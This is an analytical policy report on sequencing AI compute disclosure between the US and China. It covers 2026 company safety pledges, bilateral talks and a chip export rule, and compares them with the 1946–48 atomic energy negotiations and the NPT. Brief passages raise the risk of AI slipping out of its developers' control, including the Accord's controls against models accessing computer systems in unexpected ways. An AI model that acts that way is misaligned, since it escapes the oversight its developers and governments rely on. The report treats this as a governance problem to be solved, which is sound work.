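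A six-month lead could still be decisive if AI systems began to automate AI research, which the drafters think might lead to superhuman AI within months or a few years. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the leader could control the AI it built. The lead would be no advantage without that control, but with it the lead might be worth more than anything else the leader has. The drafters think control is unlikely with current methods, but a government that disagrees has little reason to accept the agreement.

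The admission may also overstate what the United States would lose. American companies could keep running the models they had already trained, while Chinese companies could not legally train equivalents. China would have good reason to object, because this would preserve much of the present gap unless someone published or stole the American weights.

Another objection is that governments could wait until the danger is clearer. The drafters reply that once a dangerous model exists, authorities would have to monitor what people use it for as well as control training. They considered such monitoring unnecessary for the models of August 2025, but warned that an agreement would become harder to verify the longer capabilities advanced. This is a good argument for building the register early, but a weaker one for an immediate ban at 10^24 FLOP, which would have major drawbacks even if the danger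 turned out to be distant.

The agreement would also give governments new powers to monitor computing and track researchers. The drafters accept that governments could abuse these powers, and suggest narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This argument assumes that superintelligence will arrive fairly soon and that someone will be able to control it. If either assumption is wrong, the agreement's surveillance would still have drawbacks but would not have prevented this concentration of power.

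The drafters concede that neither government is worried enough to accept a halt, and offer the stages as a way to begin anyway. The annotations to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advise against smaller steps that would let AI research continue for now, arguing that the situation is already out of control. But if neither government will accept a halt, rejecting the smaller steps would mean no agreement. The early stages would at least produce a record of large clusters and some experience in checking it.

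## Who would move first in 2026: company pledges and US–China talks

MIRI's staged plan begins with small disclosures that the United States and China make together. In 2026, leading American developers made several safety pledges, and the two governments resumed official talks on AI. Neither the pledges nor the talks have produced a public promise to report training compute. Some companies have offered to let outsiders examine their work before all their rivals do the same, but they are much more cautious about anything that would slow them down.

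### What the companies promised

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The condition makes sense for a single company, since it could pause and lose its position without slowing anyone else. But if every developer adopted it, two companies at about the same level would both keep training. Only a developer well ahead of the rest would stop, and it would need good information about its rivals to know it was ahead. Reports of large training runs could supply some of that information.

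On 28 July, leading figures from the major developers published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, they asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The request didn't oblige any company to use these tools, so none had to go first.

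Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the subject, says such tools might prove, for example, that a cluster is running models and not training them, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo is building a pilot system, with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, that repeats parts of a computation to check them. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such equipment and publishes the results, including failures.

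Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that an embedded evaluator would have the same access as an employee while a model was being developed. The evaluator could then test whether the model had crossed agreed danger thresholds.

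Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. An evaluator with this much access could easily find out how much compute a run used, but the pledges do not appear to include reporting that figure to a government or the public.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). One advantage of embedded evaluators is that they let a company open its work to an outsider without opening it to a competitor.

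Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Under this approach, each company decides for itself when to stop, and rivals have no commitment to match.

### The White House Accord

Meta signed the White House Accord two weeks later, along with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. All six made the same voluntary commitments, but the Accord includes no Chinese or small developers, so in effect it has the leading companies go first.

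The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will introduce internal controls, including ones to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review their compliance.

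Common deadlines mean that no company has to pay for an auditor long before its rivals do. But the companies choose the auditors, and the Accord is not legally enforceable. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that it also doesn't require companies to notify regulators of safety problems. A company could meet every deadline without telling the government that it was about to start a large training run.

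| Step | Type of commitment | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February policy | Conditional: a pause depends on a significant lead | Not part of the condition |
| July letter | Request to the government | No report promised, though the tools could help check one |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unconditional | Evaluators could see it, but no known duty to report it |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Matched to Anthropic's | Same |
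| Meta's delay of Muse | Unilateral decision about one model, with no wider pledge | No report promised |
| White House Accord | Same voluntary terms for all six signatories | Not among the steps announced on 3 December |

OpenAI's quick response is encouraging but weak evidence that leading developers can prompt others to disclose. The two companies are close competitors, and embedded evaluators would not stop either from training whatever it wanted. No developer further behind, and none in China, has yet matched the pledge.

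### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The American and Chinese governments had held one official AI dialogue before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024. They did not continue it after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to the choice of participants, who came from general diplomatic and security offices and lacked the technical capacity or authority to deal with frontier models.

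Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping revived the idea when they met in Beijing in May 2026. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. What each government has said publicly differs in some important details:

| Meeting | What Beijing said | What Washington said |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The two countries would hold a government dialogue on AI | Relations should rest on "fairness and reciprocity"; no matching announcement of the dialogue at first |
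| Washington, September | They would set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November | Much the same, but using Trump's term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | They should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI |

SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reports Beijing's confirmation of the May agreement, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) gives the American wording. For September, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two statements.

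The first session of the new dialogue took place shortly before the Washington summit, as part of the regular trade talks, China's Commerce Ministry announced (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, chaired the session. Including AI in the same talks as tariffs gives both sides more to bargain with, but it also means a dispute over trade or chips can disrupt the safety talks.

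The two men also discussed an emergency mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents. It was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and senior officials were contacting each other directly instead.

The claim about military AI after Shenzhen comes mainly from Bessent, who described it in a television interview the next day. China's account, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), contains only the broader language about human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.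 So even if such a commitment were sincere, neither side would learn much from it about what the other was building.

The next dialogue session was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site UDN. It is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Compute reporting and the official agenda

Neither government has publicly put compute reporting on the agenda. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would cover misuse of AI.

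On the Chinese side, the fullest list of topics comes from Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social-media account linked to Chinese state television. It identifies three areas for progress:

- agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control
- deciding which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in what detail, and what happens if it doesn't
- placing AI governance in a wider framework that gives other countries a voice

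The second item is a reporting duty, but it begins only after something has gone wrong. A government could report every incident promptly and never mention a training run of 10^27 FLOP that went smoothly. The list is also an informed account of what the talks might cover, not a Chinese negotiating position. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote in September that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda, leaving the United States to shape many of the proposed topics (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

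The War on the Rocks article *When the world's at stake* argues that monitoring training compute would be the most straightforward verifiable limit on advanced AI. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require their owners to produce usage logs. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chan thought Trump was more willing to hold talks because he was confident in the American lead.

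Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", an approach that avoids the question of who goes first (Sheehan, 2026, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*). Each country would improve safety for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share some methods for detecting dangerous capabilities. Officials would learn whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk, even if they could not verify what those counterparts did about it.

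This is probably the easiest arrangement to start, because neither side's next step depends on the other's. But that also means a government that wants to conceal a large run has little reason to declare it. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops.

Neither government can report much to the other until it gets the information from its own companies. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some state laws do. Two bills on such reporting, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is designing incident reporting methods for companies, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce their use.

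China's government has more power over its companies. Zhao explains that its regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the rules apply when a company offers an AI service to the public in mainland China. A model for internal use could fall outside them. Several agencies also share responsibility, and Lee and Hedlin say China has no specialised central body for AI safety with a clear mandate. Each country therefore has good reason to settle its domestic reporting first. Neither needs the other's permission to do that, and the resulting reports could later be the basis for an exchange between them.

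### A joint paper on verification

Twelve American, Chinese and European authors published a paper on such exchanges on 24 November through the Safe AI Forum, which also supports dialogues between scientists from different countries. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between countries to examine what the United States and China could realistically verify. It then considers how to turn a broad goal, such as safe development, into a concrete claim that someone can check.

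Shih and colleagues divide verification into three complementary approaches, which are oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. If a company claimed that its training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, an audit of its records would be a form of oversight, confidential computing might supply the proof, and meters or network taps might supply evidence from the infrastructure. Like Baker and colleagues' layers, these methods could compensate for one another's weaknesses.

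Shih and colleagues put preparation ahead of ambitious commitments. They want the United States and China to learn from each other before more capable systems require stronger measures, and they discuss how to carry out research on verification that both sides can trust. They say the methods vary in maturity and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

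If the United States and China started with joint research, their engineers could test a network tap on a rack of ordinary chips without either country declaring a cluster or exposing a model. Building the equipment together would also give each side less reason to suspect the other of tampering with it. But a government can support research for years without agreeing to use the results.

### The chip rule of 16 November

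During the talks, the United States imposed a new duty on companies that supply Chinese developers with computing power. BIS issued the rule on 16 November, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. It took effect three days later, on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

American export controls already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to provide chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also covers companies based elsewhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and intermediaries that knowingly serve them. Existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences.

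At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The threshold therefore covers clusters too small to train a frontier model in any reasonable time. Biden's order set its reporting threshold for clusters at about 100,000 H100s.

The rule gathers information mainly from data centres and chip exporters. Data centres must answer questions about who their customers are, and BIS treats any that does not answer as a potential violator. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. In that case, they can report the shipments every month instead.

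These duties resemble a followers-first rule, except that the follower never agreed to it and doesn't file the reports. American developers can keep renting abroad without disclosing anything similar to Beijing. The reports also differ from training-compute reports, because BIS may learn that a Chinese company has access to 10,000 chips in Malaysia but not whether it is using them to train a model or serve customers. Biden's abandoned rule for cloud providers would have required reports on the training run itself.

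*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) distinguishes three things that a government can check: where the chips are, who is using them, and for what. The customer questions mostly concern who is using the chips. But the rule exempts computing that Chinese companies use only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app. To apply that exemption properly, BIS would have to check what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk warns that a broad interpretation of the exemption could greatly weaken the rule.

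ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's total AI compute and a third of the compute it can use for the most advanced training, or roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of this rented compute that the rule blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Blocking half would therefore delay it by somewhat more than five months. ChinaTalk describes its compute figures as illustrative, and the delay depends heavily on whether the Commerce Department enforces the rule.

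### Does the rule help or hinder disclosure?

The rule could serve as a bargaining tool because it lets Washington grant or refuse something China wants. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August, recommended extending the American lead to gain more time to manage risks and to increase US leverage. The rule offers a way to use that leverage, because BIS will consider licences case by case and has not stated what factors it will apply. It could, for example, approve a rented cluster if the provider let inspectors verify the training runs on it. Avellar and Grunewald think that some checks on chip exports could be ready in about a year, and that the same methods could help monitor later international agreements.

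An economist's comments offer some support for the idea that pressure leads China to negotiate. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero of the bank Natixis says China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". She expects Beijing to negotiate hard with the friendlier members of Trump's team. But she is talking about the wider trade relationship, and a government that negotiates over chips may still refuse to disclose its training runs.

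Xiao argues the opposite. Writing before the rule was issued, she advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, because technical cooperation requires at least some mutual trust. BIS issued its rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting and 11 days before the reported date of the next AI session. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thought Beijing was ready to respond to further restrictions with similar measures.

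The rule could also make it riskier for Chinese companies to report honestly. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which suggests that four Chinese developers trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The developers could have obtained these chips only by renting or smuggling them. A chip registry would already risk exposing the suppliers, and the new rule gives Washington another way to cut them off.

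The early evidence is inconclusive. Trump and Xi met as planned, and in its account of the meeting China promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chips. The rule evidently did not end the talks, but negotiators had never got as far as asking either side to declare its training runs.

On disclosure, Xiao's argument is the stronger one unless Washington offers something in return. So far Washington has presented the restrictions as a way to stay ahead. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has suggested that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, but did not link this to any Chinese disclosure. Sheehan opposes any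 such link because he thinks a government that accepts safety measures only to get chips will carry them out half-heartedly.

His objection applies less to reporting than to safety research, since inspectors can check a declaration whatever its motive. An exchange of licences for verified reports could therefore work even between governments that distrust each other. China would still face the importer's risk under the Secure Chips Agreement, because Washington could stop the supply after China had complied. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump was less able to deliver on his promises after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

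## International control of atomic energy, 1946–1948: inspection first or disarmament first

The United States and China have not yet asked each other to declare their AI training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union got further with atomic energy in 1946, when both told the new United Nations that they wanted to abolish the atomic bomb. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, had about half a dozen, while the Soviet Union was secretly trying to build its first. The Americans wanted international control to be working inside the Soviet Union before they gave up their bombs, but the Soviets wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first.

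The negotiations took place in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, whose 12 members were the states on the Security Council plus Canada. Only Poland supported the Soviet Union. In May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission reported that it had reached an impasse.

### Where the stages came from

In November 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, for a policy on the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes his three-stage proposal. First, a UN agency would spread scientific information and give scientists access to basic research in every country. States would then gradually open their raw materials and plants to UN inspectors, and share the most secret practical know-how at the end of this stage. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after that.

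In December, a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky changed one rule so that a new stage could begin before the previous one was complete. A dispute over one inspection would then not have to delay everything else. The United States could have started making concessions while inspectors were still at work, but it might have had to make them before it knew whether the Soviets were cooperating.

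Byrnes took the plan to a conference in Moscow that month but left out key passages on stages. President Truman was upset, and Byrnes had to put them back. Wu (1972) explains in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the final declaration dropped the overlap and called for separate stages, each completed successfully before the next began. The Soviet Union agreed mainly because the West accepted a close link between the new commission and the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto.

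### The American sequence

Byrnes next appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its consultants, led by the public official David Lilienthal and strongly influenced by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished their plan in March 1946. They thought inspection alone could never be enough, because a state that ran its own plants for peaceful purposes could always switch them to making bombs. They therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all material that could be made into bombs and run every dangerous plant.

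The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, but Acheson's committee insisted, for reasons Wu sets out. Bush said that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had large armies. If the Americans gave up their monopoly in one step, the Soviets would be stronger. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of good faith. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted detailed stages to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants feared that such open distrust would put other countries off, but they wrote the section because someone else would have done so if they had refused.

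*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* fixed only the first major task, which was for the authority to find the world's uranium and bring it under control. It left most of the later timing to negotiation. The report said the order of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of the system but would not affect how well it worked once it was running. It also assured American readers that the United States would still have the necessary plants on its soil throughout the transition. If the plan broke down, it said, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The government published the report, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too.

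Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as the American negotiator, presented a tougher version of the plan to the UN on 14 June 1946. He added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He kept the stages but gave no date for disposing of the bombs. *A forerunner of the NPT?* (1986), by Goldschmidt, who had been scientific adviser to the French delegation, gives the order in which the United States would have handed things over.

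| Step in the American plan | What the Soviet Union would expose or give up | What the United States would expose or give up |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | Nothing specific | Some theoretical information, largely about peaceful uses |
| The authority surveys uranium worldwide | The location and size of its uranium deposits, and entry for foreign staff | Information about its own uranium and raw materials |
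| The authority takes over dangerous activities | Any plants it had built, and the right to build more | Technical know-how, then plants, then fissile material |
| Last step | Nothing further | Weapons laboratories and finished bombs |

### The hidden veto

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that this order contained a "hidden U.S. veto". The Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium before the United States had given up anything of similar value. If the United States had then withdrawn, it would have kept its bombs and plants and known where the Soviet uranium was. The Soviet Union could have withdrawn too, but it could not have made the information secret again.

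Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism at the time. He said the Soviet Union could bargain only with American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, while the United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases over half the globe. He said the American plan asked the Soviets to disclose this information immediately, after which the United States would decide whether to continue.

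The survey would also have made the Soviet Union easier to attack, because inspectors looking for uranium and atomic plants would have found some targets that American planners could use. According to Goldschmidt, the Soviet government relied on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites for protection against American bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe report that several American generals favoured using force before the Soviet Union had a bomb of its own, and that American planners had immense difficulty choosing targets because they knew little about the country.

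Under the majority's plan, the UN commission would have decided when each stage was complete. Ten of its 12 members usually sided with the United States, so the Soviet Union could not have forced a move to the stage at which the Americans gave up their bombs. Meanwhile, the Americans could have kept making them. In his letter introducing the consultants' plan, Acheson wrote that production would have to stop at some stage, but not necessarily when the authority began work. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the United States should be free to make bombs for most of the process. The American stockpile grew during the negotiations, to 13 bombs by the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948.

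Leaving early would still have carried risks for the Americans. The consultants thought the theoretical knowledge a rival gained might shorten its bomb project by a year or so, or might make no significant difference. In 1946 the Soviet project was struggling with its first reactor and with separating uranium, and even a translation of the official American history of the bomb project was useful to it. The uranium survey would also have covered the United States, which was secretly trying to monopolise the world's best uranium. But these risks were smaller than the one the Soviet Union would have taken by revealing its sites to the only country with atomic bombs.

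### The Soviet sequence

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 by proposing the opposite order, with disarmament first. States would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy existing weapons within three months of its taking effect, and within six months each would pass a law to punish violations by its own people. According to the US Energy Department's information office, OSTI, states would consider measures to ensure compliance only after the convention was in operation.

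| Step in the Soviet plan | What the Soviet Union would expose or give up | What the United States would expose or give up |
|---|---|---|
| The ban takes effect | The right to make bombs, with nobody to check | The right to make or use bombs, with nobody to check |
| Within three months | Nothing, since it had no bombs | All its bombs |
| Within six months | Legal freedom for its citizens to break the ban | The same |
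| Later, under proposals added in 1947 | Secrecy about its mines and plants, through periodic inspection | The same |

Goldschmidt calls the 1946 plan unilateral American disarmament, with no international control to show whether anyone was complying. The Soviet Union would have promised not to build a bomb, but each government would have checked its own compliance. A Soviet laboratory could have continued its work in secret after the Americans had destroyed their weapons.

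The plan offered the Soviets less security than it might seem, because the Americans would still have known how to make bombs and might have kept the nuclear fuel from their existing ones. Wu describes a 1947 debate in which the Soviet Union proposed destroying all finished and unfinished weapons but did not say what should happen to the fuel. The American delegate replied that the fuel was the real danger. Both sides agreed that it should not be destroyed, but the Soviet delegate would not discuss controlling it separately from destroying the weapons. Without control of the fuel, a government could have dismantled its bombs on schedule and later used the fuel to make new ones.

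Verifying that the United States had destroyed its bombs would have been easier in 1946 than at any later time. Goldschmidt thinks a government with so few bombs could not have hidden a significant number of them. This slightly strengthens the case for early disarmament, but it would not have reassured an American government worried about a secret Soviet programme.

### The inspection offer of 1947

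The Soviet position on inspection began to change in the autumn of 1946. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Joseph Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, had warned in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose any verification. On 7 November, Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals because the proposals did not mention international control. He suggested permanent control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

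The two sides still disagreed when the commission held its first vote on 30 December. It adopted the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

Gromyko presented a much fuller offer on 11 June 1947. An International Control Commission with its own multinational inspectors would periodically visit uranium mines and atomic plants. The inspectors could check accounts, measure and analyse materials, ask governments for explanations and study production as far as they needed to. They could carry out special investigations if they suspected a violation. The mines and plants would stay in national hands, and the commission could only make recommendations to governments and the Security Council.

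That month, *Time* magazine described the Soviet plan as "cut from old cloth". Goldschmidt took it more seriously. The day after Gromyko's speech, he wrote to colleagues in France that the Soviets were offering to raise the Iron Curtain far enough for periodic visits if the Americans raised their curtain of nuclear secrecy. He thought the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

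The biggest obstacle was still the order of the ban and inspection. Gromyko insisted that the ban be in force before states concluded the agreement on inspection. The United States would therefore have had to destroy its bombs while diplomats were still arguing about what inspectors could see. Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself recognised that a second agreement could not be guaranteed. The Soviet plan thus had a hidden veto of its own, because once the Americans had disarmed, the Soviet Union could have refused any inspection treaty strong enough to work.

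The two sides also disagreed about what inspectors should do. The Soviets ruled out stationing inspectors permanently at a plant, which they considered management rather than inspection. The majority thought that periodic visits to declared plants would not stop a state from diverting material, and that the Soviet plan provided no effective way to find undeclared plants. Special investigations might have helped to find them, but inspectors would first have needed grounds for suspicion.

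The commission rejected the proposals by nine votes to two on 5 April 1948, after spending only a few meetings on them. It endorsed a statement by experts from Canada, China, France and Britain, which Goldschmidt had helped prepare. The experts called the control scheme "fundamentally inadequate" and said it was completely unrealistic to expect a country to give up atomic weapons without assurance that nobody else could make them. Under the later nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without such weapons did accept inspection while five others kept theirs.

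### Goldschmidt's doubt

Nearly four decades later, Goldschmidt wondered whether he and his colleagues had thrown away a unique chance. They had spent months designing an international authority that would own the world's atomic industry, and were too attached to the idea to see the merits of anything less. He thought they could have used the Soviet offer as another basis for talks and hoped for a later compromise on when the Americans would dismantle their bombs. The Soviets had offered to open all their atomic facilities to periodic inspection, including uranium mines, which the later treaty left out. They never again offered to open so much of their territory.

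He thinks that if negotiations had been far enough along by the first Soviet test in August 1949, they might have led to a treaty under which only the two countries had atomic weapons, and only a small number of them. The two might later have been able to eliminate those weapons. He does not believe that either country would have renounced the bomb in 1948, and he doubts that they could have completed an inspection agreement before the Soviet test.

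Goldschmidt also raises the main objection to his own argument. The Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure that the West would reject any plan that put the ban first, so they could promise wide access with no risk of having to provide it. The majority could have tested this by accepting the inspection terms in principle and asking the Soviets to drop the condition. It rejected the whole package instead, so nobody found out in 1947 how much of the offer was sincere.

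### Other reasons for the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes and that removing one would probably not have prevented it. They warn that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Even so, some of the other causes look strong enough to have blocked an agreement whether inspection or disarmament came first.

Baruch demanded that no country be able to veto punishment for breaking the agreement. The veto had been a major condition of Soviet membership of the UN, and the Soviets had accepted stages largely in exchange for the commission's link to the Security Council, where they had a veto. The Americans now wanted to keep the stages but remove the veto. They had insisted on a veto themselves when they helped draft the UN Charter, because they did not want other countries to be able to send American forces to war. Critics such as Acheson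 and Wallace thought Baruch's demand was pointless, since a veto could not stop other countries from acting against a great power that broke the agreement. But Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which left him little room to compromise.

Distrust was growing over matters unrelated to the bomb, such as the future of Poland, Germany and Iran. The Americans had also discovered that Soviet spies had penetrated their atomic project, and Truman's decision to cut off wartime aid may have hardened Soviet attitudes. A government has little reason to accept a promise of later disarmament if it expects the other side to break it.

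Both governments were also negotiating to influence public opinion. Zaidi and Dafoe find that the American administration had given up any real hope of agreement by mid-1946 and continued the talks for propaganda. The Soviet Union wanted to embarrass the United States and learn about its atomic programme. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, accused Gromyko in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* of trying to seize the moral high ground and obscure "the basic issue, which is inspection". He suggested offering to discuss control of all weapons if inspectors could visit military sites. If the Soviets refused, he wrote, everyone would see what their claims were worth.

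The Soviet bomb programme was the most serious obstacle. Stalin had ordered a crash effort in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The first Soviet reactor started working in the last week of December 1946, days before the UN commission voted on the American plan. Many American officials thought a Soviet bomb was years away, so they felt little pressure to trade their monopoly for an early agreement. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

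### How much the order explains

In the autumn of 1948, the Soviet Union dropped its demand that the ban come first and proposed that the agreements on the ban and on control take effect at the same time. This removed the American objection to disarming before there was any inspection agreement, but the two sides still could not agree.

By the time delegates debated the matter again in November 1949, the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The United Nations' *254th plenary meeting* (1949) records the American delegate, John Hickerson, promising that the fuel would be removed from both countries' weapons at the same moment. He rejected the Soviet proposal because it left dangerous materials and plants in national hands. He also wanted continuous inspection and unrestricted searches for secret sites. The Czechoslovak delegate, Vladimír Clementis, complained that the majority still refused to say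 when the ban would begin. The timing was therefore not completely settled, but agreeing on it would not have resolved the arguments over ownership and inspection.

The debate of 1949 is imperfect evidence of how the Soviets would have responded to a simultaneous plan in 1946. By 1949 the Berlin blockade had made relations worse, and the Soviet Union had more to give up because it had a working bomb. The plan might have been received better in 1946, particularly if the United States had offered to stop making bombs when the uranium survey began. The Soviets could then have opened their sites without the American stockpile growing in the meantime.

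Such an offer would have answered a reasonable Soviet objection, but not removed Stalin's main reason to avoid inspection. Any system good enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed his bomb programme, and he would have had to stop it or admit to breaking the agreement. This would have happened whether inspectors arrived before the Americans disarmed, afterwards or on the same day. He might have given up the programme if the United States had destroyed its weapons, but Gromyko's recollection suggests otherwise.

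Sequencing therefore explains why each side found the other's plan so easy to reject, but it probably explains only a small part of the Soviet refusal to accept effective inspection. Better timing might have produced a draft agreement on periodic visits, as Goldschmidt hoped, but it would have been much less likely to get inspectors into the Soviet Union before its first test.

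## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection for states without nuclear weapons

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in the 1960s, and it took effect on 5 March 1970. It is a followers-first arrangement because it requires inspection of every member except the states that already had nuclear weapons, including these two. Almost every country has since joined. But Brazil, a member with its own uranium enrichment industry, still refuses to accept stronger inspection until the states with weapons do more to disarm.

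The treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) dates China's first test to October 1964 and India's to May 1974, so India could join only as a state without nuclear weapons.

### What each side promised

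Article III requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The state gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an account of the material, and inspectors check this against their own measurements. Treaty members also promise not to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to such a state unless safeguards apply, so a government that wants foreign reactor fuel has a reason to let inspectors in.

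These states get two promises in return. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to share it. In Article VI, all members, including the five with weapons, agree to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

The first members had 180 days to start negotiating their safeguards agreements and another 18 months to bring them into force. Article VI calls for an end to the nuclear arms race "at an early date" but sets no timetable, and no inspectorate checks progress.

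A treaty with equal inspection would probably have excluded the Soviet Union. In 1947 the Soviets had offered periodic visits to their atomic plants, but only if a ban on the bomb came first. By 1967 they had consistently refused to admit foreign inspectors, according to The Press' *Nuclear Treaty Appeals* (1967).

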